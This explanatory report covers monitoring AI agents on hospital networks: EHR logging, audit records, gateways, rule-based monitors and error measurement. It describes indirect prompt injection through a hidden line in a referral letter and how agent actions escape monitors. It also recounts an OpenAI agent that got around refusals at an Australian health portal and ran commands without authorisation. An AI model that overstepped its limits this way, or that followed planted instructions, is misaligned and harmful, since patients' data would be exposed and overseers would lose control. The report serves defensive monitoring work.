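# Monitoring AI agents in hospital networks for unusual data access and API calls

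## What AI agents do on a hospital network and how their access goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and making calls to other software. Hospitals have begun to give agents work that staff usually do on a computer. Imprivata (2026), a company that sells login and access software to hospitals, lists clinical documentation, triage, care coordination and prescriptions among the tasks. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, adds scheduling, insurance authorisations and discharge planning. Nearly all of this work draws on the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's system of patient records. An agent with access to one chart often has access to thousands, and can open them far faster than a clerk can. This explains the interest in monitors, which are software that reads an agent's inputs, internal state or actions and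 decides whether to allow, hold, block or report them.

Imprivata commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US health leaders who oversee identity security or AI strategy, and published the results in September 2026. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* reports that 28% said their organisation already had agents in production, 44% were running pilots, and another 21% expected to deploy within a year. Imprivata has a commercial interest in the answers, since it launched a product for managing the identities of AI agents in March 2026. Brinsa also points out that Imprivata's account of the method omits recruitment, response rate and the questionnaire. Respondents estimated that agents take part in about a third of clinical operational workflows, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than a third of them having any agent in production.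 The survey is fair evidence that agents have reached many US hospitals, but it is too weak to establish the exact share.

### One insurance authorisation, call by call

The following example is invented, including its patients and numbers. A large hospital group runs an agent that prepares insurance authorisation requests. Many US insurers pay for a costly scan, drug or operation only if they have approved it beforehand, so the hospital must send a form with supporting evidence from the patient's chart. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day and makes about 12 tool calls for each, or about 24,000 calls a day.

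A tool call is a request that an agent sends to other software, such as "fetch the laboratory results of patient X". The model only produces text, so a surrounding program looks for requests written in an agreed format. When it finds one, it runs the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. A trace is the ordered record of one task, including its inputs, tool calls, arguments and results.

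The software an agent connects to has an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that it accepts from other programs. The standard format and API for health records is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a chart into pieces with fixed names, such as Condition for a diagnosis, Observation for a measurement or laboratory result, and Coverage for insurance. To get the laboratory results of patient 4711, a program sends a line such as `GET /Observation?patient=4711&category=laboratory`, and the server returns the matching entries.

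The hospital has connected the example agent through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which writes that line for it. MCP is an open standard for linking agents to tools and data sources. The server gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes, and turns the model's choice into the corresponding FHIR request.

Suppose an outside clinic has referred patient 4711 for a scan of the lower back. The agent's twelve calls might run as follows.

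| Call | What the agent does | Who wrote the text that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the next order from the work queue | Hospital staff |
| 2 | Opens the referral letter, a scanned document | The outside clinic |
| 3 | Reads name and date of birth (Patient) | Registration desk |
| 4 | Reads insurance details (Coverage) | Registration desk |
| 5 | Reads diagnoses (Condition) | Hospital clinicians |
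| 6 | Reads drugs tried so far (MedicationRequest) | Hospital clinicians |
| 7 | Reads earlier scan reports (DiagnosticReport) | Radiologists, some of them elsewhere |
| 8 | Reads clinic notes (DocumentReference) | Hospital clinicians, at times with a patient's message pasted in |
| 9 | Looks up the insurer's rules for this scan | The insurer |
| 10 | Drafts the form | The hospital's form software |
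| 11 | Attaches the notes and reports that support it | The hospital's form software |
| 12 | Sends the form | The insurer's system |

Calls 1 to 9 only read data. Calls 10 and 11 write data, but only within the hospital, where someone can still correct a mistake. Call 12 sends patient data to another organisation, and the hospital cannot take it back.

Outside text enters at calls 2 and 9, and it can enter at calls 7 and 8. The surrounding program adds it to the same running text that holds the hospital's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Attackers can exploit this with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in material the agent reads. For example, a line of white type at the foot of the referral letter might tell the agent to attach the charts of the next ten patients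 in the queue. The attacker can do this without a hospital account, as long as they can get a letter into the file. Every call that followed would still be a well-formed request that the agent had permission to make.

Bad access has four causes: an agent can follow planted text, it can exceed its task without anyone prompting it, a thief can use its credentials, or the hospital may have given it too much access or never approved it. Distinguishing these causes is useful because each leaves evidence in a different place.

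### When the agent exceeds its task

If the insurer wants proof of six weeks of physiotherapy and the chart of patient 4711 contains none, an agent that keeps trying to complete the form might search the psychiatric notes or open a relative's record, even with no attacker involved.

A real case of the same kind occurred in Australia in June 2026, though it involved an outside agent belonging to OpenAI and a government statistics portal rather than a hospital's system. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, as part of an internal test OpenAI had asked the agent to find information on public medicine spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute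 of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (18 June in earlier reports), it turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

There the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. The portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, according to the defence minister, Richard Marles, in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a claim by the Cloud Security Alliance that the agent appeared to try to hide its activity. The passages of OpenAI's email quoted by Information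 Age contain nothing to support this, so the claim is best treated as unresolved.

Government systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after the event. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the review was prompted by the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI said it had taken the time between discovering the intrusion and reporting it to validate and investigate the facts.

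The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's agent might do the same, but it does help show what to monitor. Checking user accounts would not have revealed the intrusion, because there was no account to examine. The intrusion came to light through the operator's record of its own agent, not through the portal's defences. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that before the break-in the portal had been returning refusals, which the agent then worked around. A monitor that counted refusals could have flagged them while the task was still running.

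### Planted text and stolen credentials

Evidence from hospitals is thinner for these two causes. Bettelheim reports experts' concern that an outsider could inject prompts into a bot working under a physician's supervision and have it look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. The article names no case of this, but such attacks could go unnoticed, since a hospital that keeps no traces would struggle to tell a redirected call from an ordinary one. Controlled tests can show whether injection detectors catch such text in time.

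An agent's access can also be stolen. An agent typically proves its identity with a token, a long secret string sent with each API call, and anyone who copies the token may be able to make the same calls from another machine. The agent's trace would not show these calls, because the agent did not make them. The extra reads would appear only in the audit log, the EHR's record of who opened or changed which patient's data and when, and they would be listed under the agent's name. A monitor that uses only traces would miss the theft, however good its model of the agent's behaviour, but one that compares traces with the audit log could find reads that match no call in any trace.

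The security company Semperis surveyed 1,100 IT and security professionals across several industries. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports that 75% of those in healthcare expected AI-driven attacks on the systems that manage logins and permissions. Only 27% were confident of a full recovery if an AI agent exposed administrator credentials. These figures reflect respondents' opinions and do not count actual thefts. The report advises separating agents from human users and planning on the assumption that attackers will eventually compromise some agents.

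### Too much access, or no approval

The authorisation agent needs to read the charts of patients with a pending request. Its installers may have given it access to every chart in the hospital, plus the right to change orders, because one broad account was quicker to set up. Some agents log in under a clinician's account and so have all of that clinician's access. Brinsa argues for narrower limits, under which permission to prepare an authorisation does not include permission to submit it, and access to a patient's data ends when that patient's task ends.

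Excess access may do no harm for months, but it determines how much damage a planted instruction or a stolen token can do. It is also hard to detect with a monitor that relies on a baseline, a description of normal behaviour learned from past records. If the agent has opened unnecessary charts since its first day, the baseline will include those reads as normal.

An agent that nobody approved is a harder problem, because nobody has attached a monitor to it. The best-documented hospital case is from Ontario. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, sets out what the hospital reported. On 23 September 2024, Otter.ai, a transcription tool the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded a virtual meeting in which hospital physicians discussed liver patients. A physician who had left in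 June 2023 was still on the invitation because the organiser had never removed him. He had used his personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024, the tool found the meeting in his personal calendar and joined the call without him.

The hospital learned of the recording because the tool automatically emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to a list of 65 people after the meeting. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, presumes that one or more of them alerted the hospital. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. Fifty-three of the 65 people confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital reported the breach to the regulator on 17 December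 2024, 85 days after the meeting.

Scassa calls the tool an AI agent, which is debatable on a strict definition, since joining a meeting, transcribing it and emailing the result could be a fixed routine in which a model chooses very little. The access failure is the same either way. The patients' details leaked through a conversation rather than the record system, so an EHR audit log would not have shown the leak. The hospital later configured its firewall to stop people on site from using such tools, but that might not have stopped this one, which belonged to a man who no longer worked there. The commissioner's office recommended a more direct control, a virtual lobby in which the host must admit each participant by hand.

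In the Imprivata survey, 72% of respondents said that their organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) gives the frequency as "at least sometimes", and Brinsa gives it as "at least occasionally". The figure is therefore a share of respondents, not of deployments, and it covers tools that are not agents. Respondents reported unapproved deployments more often where a chief AI officer oversaw AI strategy (73%) than where a chief information officer (54%) or a chief information security officer (44%) did. This may be because dedicated AI leaders find more of what was already there, an explanation that Brinsa credits to the survey report. A hospital has to find its agents before it can monitor them, yet 86% of respondents were fairly confident that they could already fully control what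 their agents do.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

Suppose the hospital does know about its authorisation agent and monitors it. One day, 20 of the agent's 24,000 tool calls are bad, for whatever reason. The monitor flags 18 of them, along with 240 normal calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad calls | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Normal calls | 240 | 23,740 | 23,980 |
| Total | 258 | 23,742 | 24,000 |

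Recall is the share of bad events that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal events that it flags, 240 of 23,980, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are bad, 18 of 258, or 7%. The base rate is the share of all events that are bad, 20 of 24,000, or one in 1,200.

Precision is only 7%, despite a recall of 90%, because normal calls are so numerous that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the bad calls caught. With 2 bad calls a day instead of 20, and the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall below 1%.

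Percentages reported for different monitors are comparable only if they count the same thing, such as calls or requests. If a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% per call, and false alarms fall independently on the twelve calls of a normal request, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. On 2,000 requests a day, that means more than 220 interrupted authorisations.

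Prompt injection test results usually include another figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For example, if testers plant instructions in 50 referral letters and the unmonitored agent carries out 10 of them, the rate is 20%. If they then add a blocking monitor, which must approve or reject each tool call before it executes, and 2 attacks succeed, the rate falls to 4%. The 4% alone would overstate the monitor's effect, because the agent ignored the instructions in 40 of the letters without the monitor. The monitor stopped 8 of the 10 attacks that would otherwise have worked.

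## Recording what the agent does and under whose name

A monitor can flag only the calls that reach it, and unrecorded calls can also distort its measured recall. If testers take their list of bad events from the log the monitor reads, they won't count a bad call missing from that log as either caught or missed. Before choosing a detection method, a hospital therefore needs to know which of an agent's actions each log covers, and whether a reader can tell the agent's entries from those of the people around it.

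### Where a hospital can record calls

When the authorisation agent reads a clinic note for patient 4711 (call 8 in the example), the request passes from the agent program, which runs the model, through the MCP server to the EHR. At either step, a hospital can add a gateway, a program that relays traffic and can log or refuse it. An MCP gateway sits between the agent program and its tool servers, and an API gateway sits in front of the EHR. The operating system on the agent's machine also handles the files the agent opens and its network connections.

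| Where | What the record typically holds | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR audit log | Account, patient, part of the chart, type of action, time | The agent's reasons, its calls to other software, any access the EHR fails to log | The EHR vendor determines what the log can hold; the hospital reviews it |
| API gateway | Token, request, response status and size, time | The agent's reasons, traffic that reaches the EHR by another route | Usually the hospital |
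| MCP gateway | Tool name, arguments, results, message headers | Anything the agent does without a tool server behind the gateway | The hospital, or the vendor if it hosts the agent |
| Agent program's trace | Instructions, text the model read, tool calls, arguments, results | Later actions of programs the agent started, calls a thief makes with its token | Whoever runs the agent, often a vendor |
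| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The content of messages, the tool, the patient | Whoever runs the machine |

Suppose planted text in the referral letter makes the agent open the chart of patient 4712. The EHR audit log would show that the agent's account read a note from that chart at 10:14, an entry that looks like any other read. The trace would show the letter, the planted line and the call that followed. The operating system's record would show an encrypted connection to the EHR, much like hundreds of others that morning. An API gateway would also record failed requests, which matter because an agent may try several blocked routes before it finds one that works, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare portal.

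To join these records, the hospital needs a shared identifier in all of them. The agent program can create one for each task and attach it to every tool call, and the MCP server can copy it into the FHIR request. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring which agent actions a control checks, carried such identifiers in a metadata field of the MCP message or in the headers of the web request. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match entries by time and patient, which becomes unreliable when an agent handles several requests at once.

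Control over the records is often a bigger obstacle than their format. If a vendor hosts the agent, the hospital may have only the EHR audit log and the API gateway's log, which don't record why the agent made a call. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a US industry coalition, warns that healthcare organisations often know little about the AI components that reach them through layers of subcontractors and open-source software. It recommends contracts that require transparency and advance notice of changes. For an agent, the contract should at least give the hospital the full traces, set how quickly they arrive, and require notice when the vendor adds a tool. A monitor that blocks calls needs to receive each call before it runs, so a nightly export of traces would support only monitoring after the fact.

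When an AI feature is built into the EHR, one company may supply both the agent and the log of what it did. If the feature reads the database from inside the EHR, an API gateway will not record those reads. The hospital then depends on the vendor's records and should ask how it could verify them.

### Agents that share a login

Some agents use a clinician's login. Suppose the authorisation agent uses Dr Osei's login, and the audit log shows that Osei opened 60 charts between 9 and 10 a.m. She opened 8 and the agent opened 52, but the entries don't show whether she or the agent opened a given chart. Ten charts opened in one second would suggest software, but an agent working more slowly could look like a busy doctor.

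The mixture also weakens later detection, because 60 charts an hour would count as normal for Osei in a baseline learned from this log. A thief with her password could then read 40 an hour without standing out. If the agent misbehaves, the hospital cannot disable its account without locking Osei out too. She may also have to answer for reads she did not make and could not see.

A service account, which is a login for software, avoids attributing the agent's reads to a doctor. However, if the authorisation agent, a scheduling agent and a nightly billing job share one account, the audit log shows that software opened the chart but not which program did so, or for whom.

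TechTarget reports that about 66% of healthcare respondents to the Semperis survey said their organisations registered, authenticated and authorised AI identities. Nearly half said they did this separately from human identities. Semperis sells identity security and the answers are self-reported, so these figures show only that separate handling is far from universal. Respondents also estimated that, on average, a third of their workforce had AI installed on local machines, where it could reach encryption keys and the keys used to log in to other computers. A program with access to such keys may be able to act under any identity those keys unlock, even if the hospital has registered a separate identity for it.

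The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and to record, for every call, the person it is acting for. Both names must reach the EHR with the request. One existing method, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020), defines a token that can identify the person in its `sub` field and the software acting for that person in its `act` field. The EHR must read both fields and copy them into its log. If it cannot, the MCP server can write its own audit record, but only for requests that pass through it.

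### One call as an audit record

FHIR has a standard format for such a record, called AuditEvent, which uses "agent" to mean any actor involved in the event. IHE, an organisation that specifies how health systems should use standards together, publishes a guide called *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, which lists people, organisations, software and devices as possible actors. An AuditEvent can therefore have one `agent` entry for the AI agent and another for a human.

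The record below covers call 8, in which the authorisation agent reads clinic note 8802 for patient 4711. A clerk with staff number 0317 is responsible for the request. The field names follow Release 5 of the standard, and all the values are invented.

| AuditEvent field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `code` | `read` | What happened |
| `action` | `R` | A read, as opposed to a change or deletion |
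| `recorded` | 2026-10-12, 14:14:07 UTC | When the system made the record |
| `outcome` | Success | Whether the request worked |
| `patient` | Patient/4711 | Whose chart it was |
| `agent[1].who` | Device/authorisation-agent-01 | The AI agent |
| `agent[1].requestor` | true | The AI agent initiated this call |
| `agent[1].policy` | Identifier of the authorisation access policy | The policy that allowed it to take part |
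| `agent[1].authorization` | Coverage authorisation | The permitted purpose |
| `agent[1].network` | 10.20.4.16 | Where on the network the call came from |
| `agent[1]`, extension `OnBehalfOf` | Practitioner/0317 | The person the AI agent was acting for |
| `agent[2].who` | Practitioner/0317 | The clerk |
| `agent[2].requestor` | false | The clerk did not initiate this particular call |
| `source.observer` | Device/ehr-server | The system that detected and reported the event |
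| `entity[1].what` | DocumentReference/8802 | The note |
| `entity[2].what` | Identifier of task 20261012-0934 | A link to the agent's trace |

HL7, the standards organisation that publishes FHIR, makes few of these fields compulsory. Its specification requires the `code` field and an observer, for instance, but leaves the policy, network location and purpose optional. An audit record can therefore be valid without containing enough information to judge an agent's access. Some fields also have different names in FHIR Release 4, which many hospital systems still run. For example, `code` is called `subtype` in that release.

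The link between the agent and the clerk is the least settled part. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* defines `OnBehalfOf` for an actor working on behalf of another, but labels the extension a draft at maturity level 1. The original request in HL7's issue tracker concerned two practitioners working for different organisations, because a plain list of actors did not show who worked for whom. The extension also suits an AI agent, but a hospital cannot assume its EHR will write it or its monitoring software will read it.

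The hospital must also decide who counts as the requestor, since IHE allows only one per event. The clerk started the task, but the agent chose to open this note. Another HL7 guide, *Situational Awareness for Novel Epidemic Response*, has an entry for a human requestor and marks the destination system as a non-requestor. When an AI agent picks its own calls, marking the agent as requestor records each read more accurately. The hospital must at least be consistent, because a monitor that counts reads by requestor would otherwise split one agent's activity across dozens of staff.

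`OnBehalfOf` identifies the person the agent was working for, but even a complete record does not show that this person approved or knew about the read. If planted text causes the agent to open another patient's chart, the entry will still name clerk 0317.

### How many actions escape a check

An agent that can run programs or open network connections may act without making a tool call. Toyoda and colleagues tested how much a control misses as a result. They sorted each action into one of three groups:

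- **Checked:** the action passed through a point where the control evaluated it, whether the control then allowed or denied it.
- **Prevented:** something outside the control's policy, such as a network block, stopped the action.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect with no evaluation and no block.

The test replayed a fixed list of 15 actions through a real agent program. It used no language model, so every run attempted the same actions. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials directly.

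A separate sensor, Tracee, recorded events in the kernel, the core of the operating system that programs rely on to reach files and the network. The framework compared this record with the control's decisions and counted an action as bypassed if Tracee recorded it taking effect but the control had no decision for it. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action and log the refusal, because a control that had not finished starting would have produced false bypasses.

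The tests covered eight arrangements, from no control to a control in the kernel. Most runs used an agent program called Pi. One arrangement also ran on a second program, OpenClaw, and produced identical counts. The gateways were Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the open-source agentgateway. The controls inside the agent program were Pi's own permission checks and policy engine, and the kernel control was ActPlane.

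| Arrangement | Tool calls checked | Direct actions checked | Actions that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi's permission checks plus a gateway | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The two arrangements missed the same number of actions, but only one action, a network message sent over a protocol called UDP, escaped both. In another arrangement, a rule that blocked direct outgoing connections stopped both of the direct network actions on the list, including this one. A hospital that combined all three measures should therefore let none of the 15 actions take effect unchecked, although Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination.

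Adding a second control of a similar kind would help much less. The paper lists 15 routes by which an agent can act and predicts that five escape every control outside the kernel. One is a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it ends. But the 15 test actions used only four of the routes, so the predictions for the other 11 are untested. In the paper's survey of existing systems, gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system that enforced rules from the kernel.

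The 53% depends on the mix of actions that the researchers put on the list, so it does not estimate how often a hospital's agent would escape its monitor. An authorisation agent that can only call a fixed set of FHIR tools would have few ways to perform the eight direct actions, while one that can write and run its own code would have many. The study also did not measure whether the controls made good decisions, and it would count every request through a gateway as checked even if the gateway approved them all.

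A hospital can also record access at the EHR, an advantage the study did not test. An agent that can run code might find its EHR token in a settings file and send its own FHIR request. The request would skip the MCP gateway, but it would still arrive at the API gateway if the hospital had closed every other route to the EHR. The extra read would then stand out because it has no matching tool call. If the agent sent an outside address a note it had already read, the EHR access records would not show it, so the hospital would still need to block direct outgoing connections.

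### Reads that leave no audit entry

Comparing logs in this way assumes that the EHR audit log is complete, and a recent disclosure by Epic casts doubt on that. Epic supplies nearly 44% of the US market for acute-care record systems, according to KLAS Research figures cited in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026). Its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said at a conference in September 2026 that the company had used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to find security flaws in its software.

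Stirling Martin, Epic's chief security officer, told The New York Times that certain configurations of MyChart, Epic's patient portal, could let someone view patient records without the access appearing in an audit trail, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. Epic had been testing how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records.

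It is less clear whether an intruder could also have changed records unseen. According to Hook, Times reporter Christopher Rowland said the AI tool had not verified this, and Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026) reports that Martin did not specify either way. Neither Faulkner nor the company said a breach had occurred. But the audit log alone could not show whether one had, because the flaw would have kept such an intrusion out of it.

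Faulkner said that hundreds of projects were paused and that about six more weeks of security work remained. According to Infobae, a spokeswoman said a day later that Epic's development schedule had not changed since its August user meeting. The press accounts do not identify the affected configurations, so a hospital that uses MyChart would have to ask Epic whether its own is affected.

A hospital can look for some logging gaps itself. In the running example, calls 3 to 8 of each request read from the patient's chart, so 2,000 requests a day produce 12,000 reads. Comparing the traces with the audit log, which can reveal a stolen token, can also reveal these gaps. A successful read in the traces with no matching audit entry suggests one. This comparison might not have exposed the MyChart flaw, because the agent reaches the EHR through FHIR and an intruder could have used the portal. To cover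 the portal, the hospital would also need to compare the portal's network or web-server logs with the audit log.

### Legal duties to log and review

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) already requires logging and review. A hospital must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information (45 CFR 164.312(b)). It must also regularly review records such as audit logs, access reports and security incident reports (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)). Neither provision lists the fields a log must contain or sets an interval for review, so a log could satisfy the general wording but be of little use for monitoring an agent.

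Section 164.312(a)(2)(i) of the Security Rule requires a unique name or number for identifying and tracking each user. The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". It does not mention AI agents, but an agent that shares a doctor's login defeats the purpose of tracking who did what.

The US Department of Health and Human Services published a proposed revision of the Security Rule on 6 January 2025. The revision would require hospitals to monitor activity in relevant systems in real time and alert staff to signs of unauthorised access. It is not binding unless the department issues a final rule, so anyone building a monitor should check the Federal Register for one before treating real-time monitoring as a legal duty.

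In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 26(6) requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only prepares insurance requests may fall into neither group.

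The European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, requires EHR systems to log who accessed data, whose data it was, which categories they opened and when. These requirements apply from March 2029, starting with data such as patient summaries and electronic prescriptions.

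## Checking each call against written rules

A blocking monitor can check each tool call against the hospital's written rules and refuse any call that breaks one. This needs no machine learning, and the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result. Some rules can be checked from the call alone, while others require a record of what the agent did earlier in the task.

### Rules that need only the current call

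For the authorisation agent, a hospital might start with four rules:

- The agent may use only the tools in its twelve-call routine, so a request to change a drug order fails.
- It may read only the FHIR data types that the routine needs, such as Coverage and Condition.
- It may open only the chart of the patient whose request it is handling.
- A single search may return no more than 50 entries.

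The monitor can check all four rules using the tool's name, its arguments and a few fixed settings. For the patient rule, it also needs to know which patient the task concerns. It should get this from the work queue rather than from the model, because planted text could cause the model to name a different patient.

A cap on one search does not stop an agent from running the search a thousand times, so the hospital also needs a running total. *RATION* (2026), a design for risk-based access control, keeps a separate total for each limited quantity. It blocks any call that would exceed an explicit limit and tells the agent which rule applied. When a call would exceed a softer threshold for unusual activity, it holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 40 reads would rise to 60, 90 and 135 after three holds. This avoids constant interruptions,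 but an agent following planted instructions could get past the threshold by persisting, so a fixed cap is safer for patient charts.

Rules can also cover what an agent writes. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes 11 rules for checking each change a radiology agent proposes. For example, every clinical statement must cite a source that exists and belongs to the same patient and examination. The source must also be the current version unless the agent marks the statement as historical. The agent may forward results only to authorised recipients, and it gets at most two chances to correct a rejected action.

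US privacy rules generally limit access to the minimum necessary for the purpose. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a hospital must therefore apply this limit before the agent retrieves a record. Filtering the agent's output is too late, because the agent has already read the data.

### Rules that need the history

Whether a call is acceptable can depend on what happened earlier. An agent might be allowed to open psychiatric notes only after the hospital's consent system has recorded the patient's permission. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives two further examples. One rule blocks a high-risk agent from sending anything outside the organisation until a person has approved it. Another bars an agent that has read data on one side of an information barrier from accessing data on the other side. The barrier rule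 needs a ledger that all agents share, since one agent may read the data and pass it to another.

Temporal logic is a compact notation for such rules. Here □ means "at every step", ◆ means "at this step or an earlier one", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The patient rule needs no history:

*Whenever the agent reads a chart, the chart must belong to the patient in the current task.*

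□ ∀p ( reads(p) → task_patient(p) )

The new-address rule does need history:

*Once the agent has read outside text, it may send messages only to addresses that a hospital lookup has already returned during this task.*

□ ∀a ( ( sends(a) ∧ ◆outside_text ) → ◆known(a) )

Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the referral letter for patient 4711, telling the agent to collect patient 4712's notes and email its findings to an address in the letter. The table shows a shortened trace of six proposed calls, with the information available to the monitor just before each one.

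| Step | Proposed call | Outside text read? | Known addresses | Patient rule | New-address rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the next order, for patient 4711 | No | None | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Open 4711's referral letter | No | None | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | Read 4711's insurance details, which include the insurer's address | Yes | None | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Read a clinic note of 4711 | Yes | Insurer | Pass | Pass |
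| 5 | Read a clinic note of 4712 | Yes | Insurer | **Fail** | Pass |
| 6 | Email 4711's note to the address in the letter | Yes | Insurer | Pass | **Fail** |

The patient rule passes step 6 because that call reads no chart, and the new-address rule passes step 5 because that call sends nothing. Step 6 would have been allowed if the agent had written to the insurer or had not opened any outside text.

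This agent opens a referral letter in nearly every task, so the new-address rule effectively limits it to a list of permitted recipients. The outside-text condition matters more for an agent that mostly handles text written by hospital staff. An agent that sends appointment letters, for example, may often have good reason to write to a new address.

Both formulas refer only to the present and the past, so the monitor can check them before the call runs. A rule such as "after opening a chart, the agent must record a reason" refers to the future, so the monitor cannot confirm a violation until the task ends.

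### Privacy principles as rules

History-dependent rules can also come from data-protection law. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, translated four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) into checks on an agent's trace. Their system, C-Trace, turns each run into a sequence of events, each of one of six types: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool result, consent and erasure request. It labels each event with the categories of data it carries, such as health information or a date of birth, and the purposes it serves. A policy written in advance assigns a purpose to each tool and lists the data each purpose needs.

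C-Trace then tests each event against four predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false.

| Principle | Condition | Attack it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Before an event processes data for a purpose, an earlier event must record consent for that purpose, unless the policy exempts it | A user falsely claims to have consented |
| Purpose limitation | The policy must declare every purpose the event serves | A user asks the agent to reuse data for something else |
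| Data minimisation | A tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs | A user asks the agent to collect extra details |
| Erasure | After a request to erase a person's data, no later event may disclose that person's identifier | A user asks the agent to recall the erased details |

In C-Trace, only the application's own consent mechanism can create a consent event. If a user types "I already consented yesterday", C-Trace treats it as ordinary text. A hospital would need to adapt its consent check, because the GDPR also allows the use of health data for care without consent (Article 9(2)(h)).

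If an event satisfies all four predicates, C-Trace forwards it. If the event fails any of them and the policy includes a suitable rewrite, C-Trace redacts the event, for example by removing a category of data the task does not need, and checks it again. If there is no suitable rewrite, C-Trace blocks the event. It keeps blocked events in the audit trace but leaves them out of the trace used for later checks.

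The medical test case, MedAgent, is modelled on MedAgentBench, Stanford's simulated EHR for testing medical agents. Kahani and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and set it up not to refuse requests, so that any protection came from the monitor. They ran 50 dialogues for each of the four attacks with prompts that a program generated from a few seed requests, and another 50 that opened with a prompt from a public attack collection. They compared C-Trace with two tools that keep no record of earlier events: a filter that blocks listed sensitive categories (labelled "regex") and Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data.

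| MedAgent, % (generated / public prompts) | No monitor | Regex | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent attack succeeds | 100 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Purpose attack succeeds | 46 / 100 | 40 / 94 | 40 / 98 | 0 / 0 |
| Extra-data attack succeeds | 70 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 24 / 68 | 0 / 0 |
| Erasure attack succeeds | 14 / 66 | 14 / 66 | 14 / 66 | 0 / 0 |
| Average over all 400 attacks | 62 | 38 | 50 | 0 |

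The regex filter stopped the extra-data attacks but few others. It raised no false alarms on 50 ordinary requests but raised them on 56% of 50 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as looking up a chart a second time. Presidio raised false alarms on 2% of each set, and C-Trace raised none. In all the attacks, the user made the harmful request directly, so the test did not cover instructions planted in a document.

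### Why C-Trace scored 0%, and when it does not

A separate program decided whether each attack had succeeded. It counted a consent attack as successful if a call for a consent-only purpose had gone through without earlier consent, and the consent predicate blocks exactly those calls. If the labels are correct, C-Trace blocks every event that would count as a successful attack, so the 0% success rate follows from the definitions. This result confirms that the code applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules cover every harmful disclosure.

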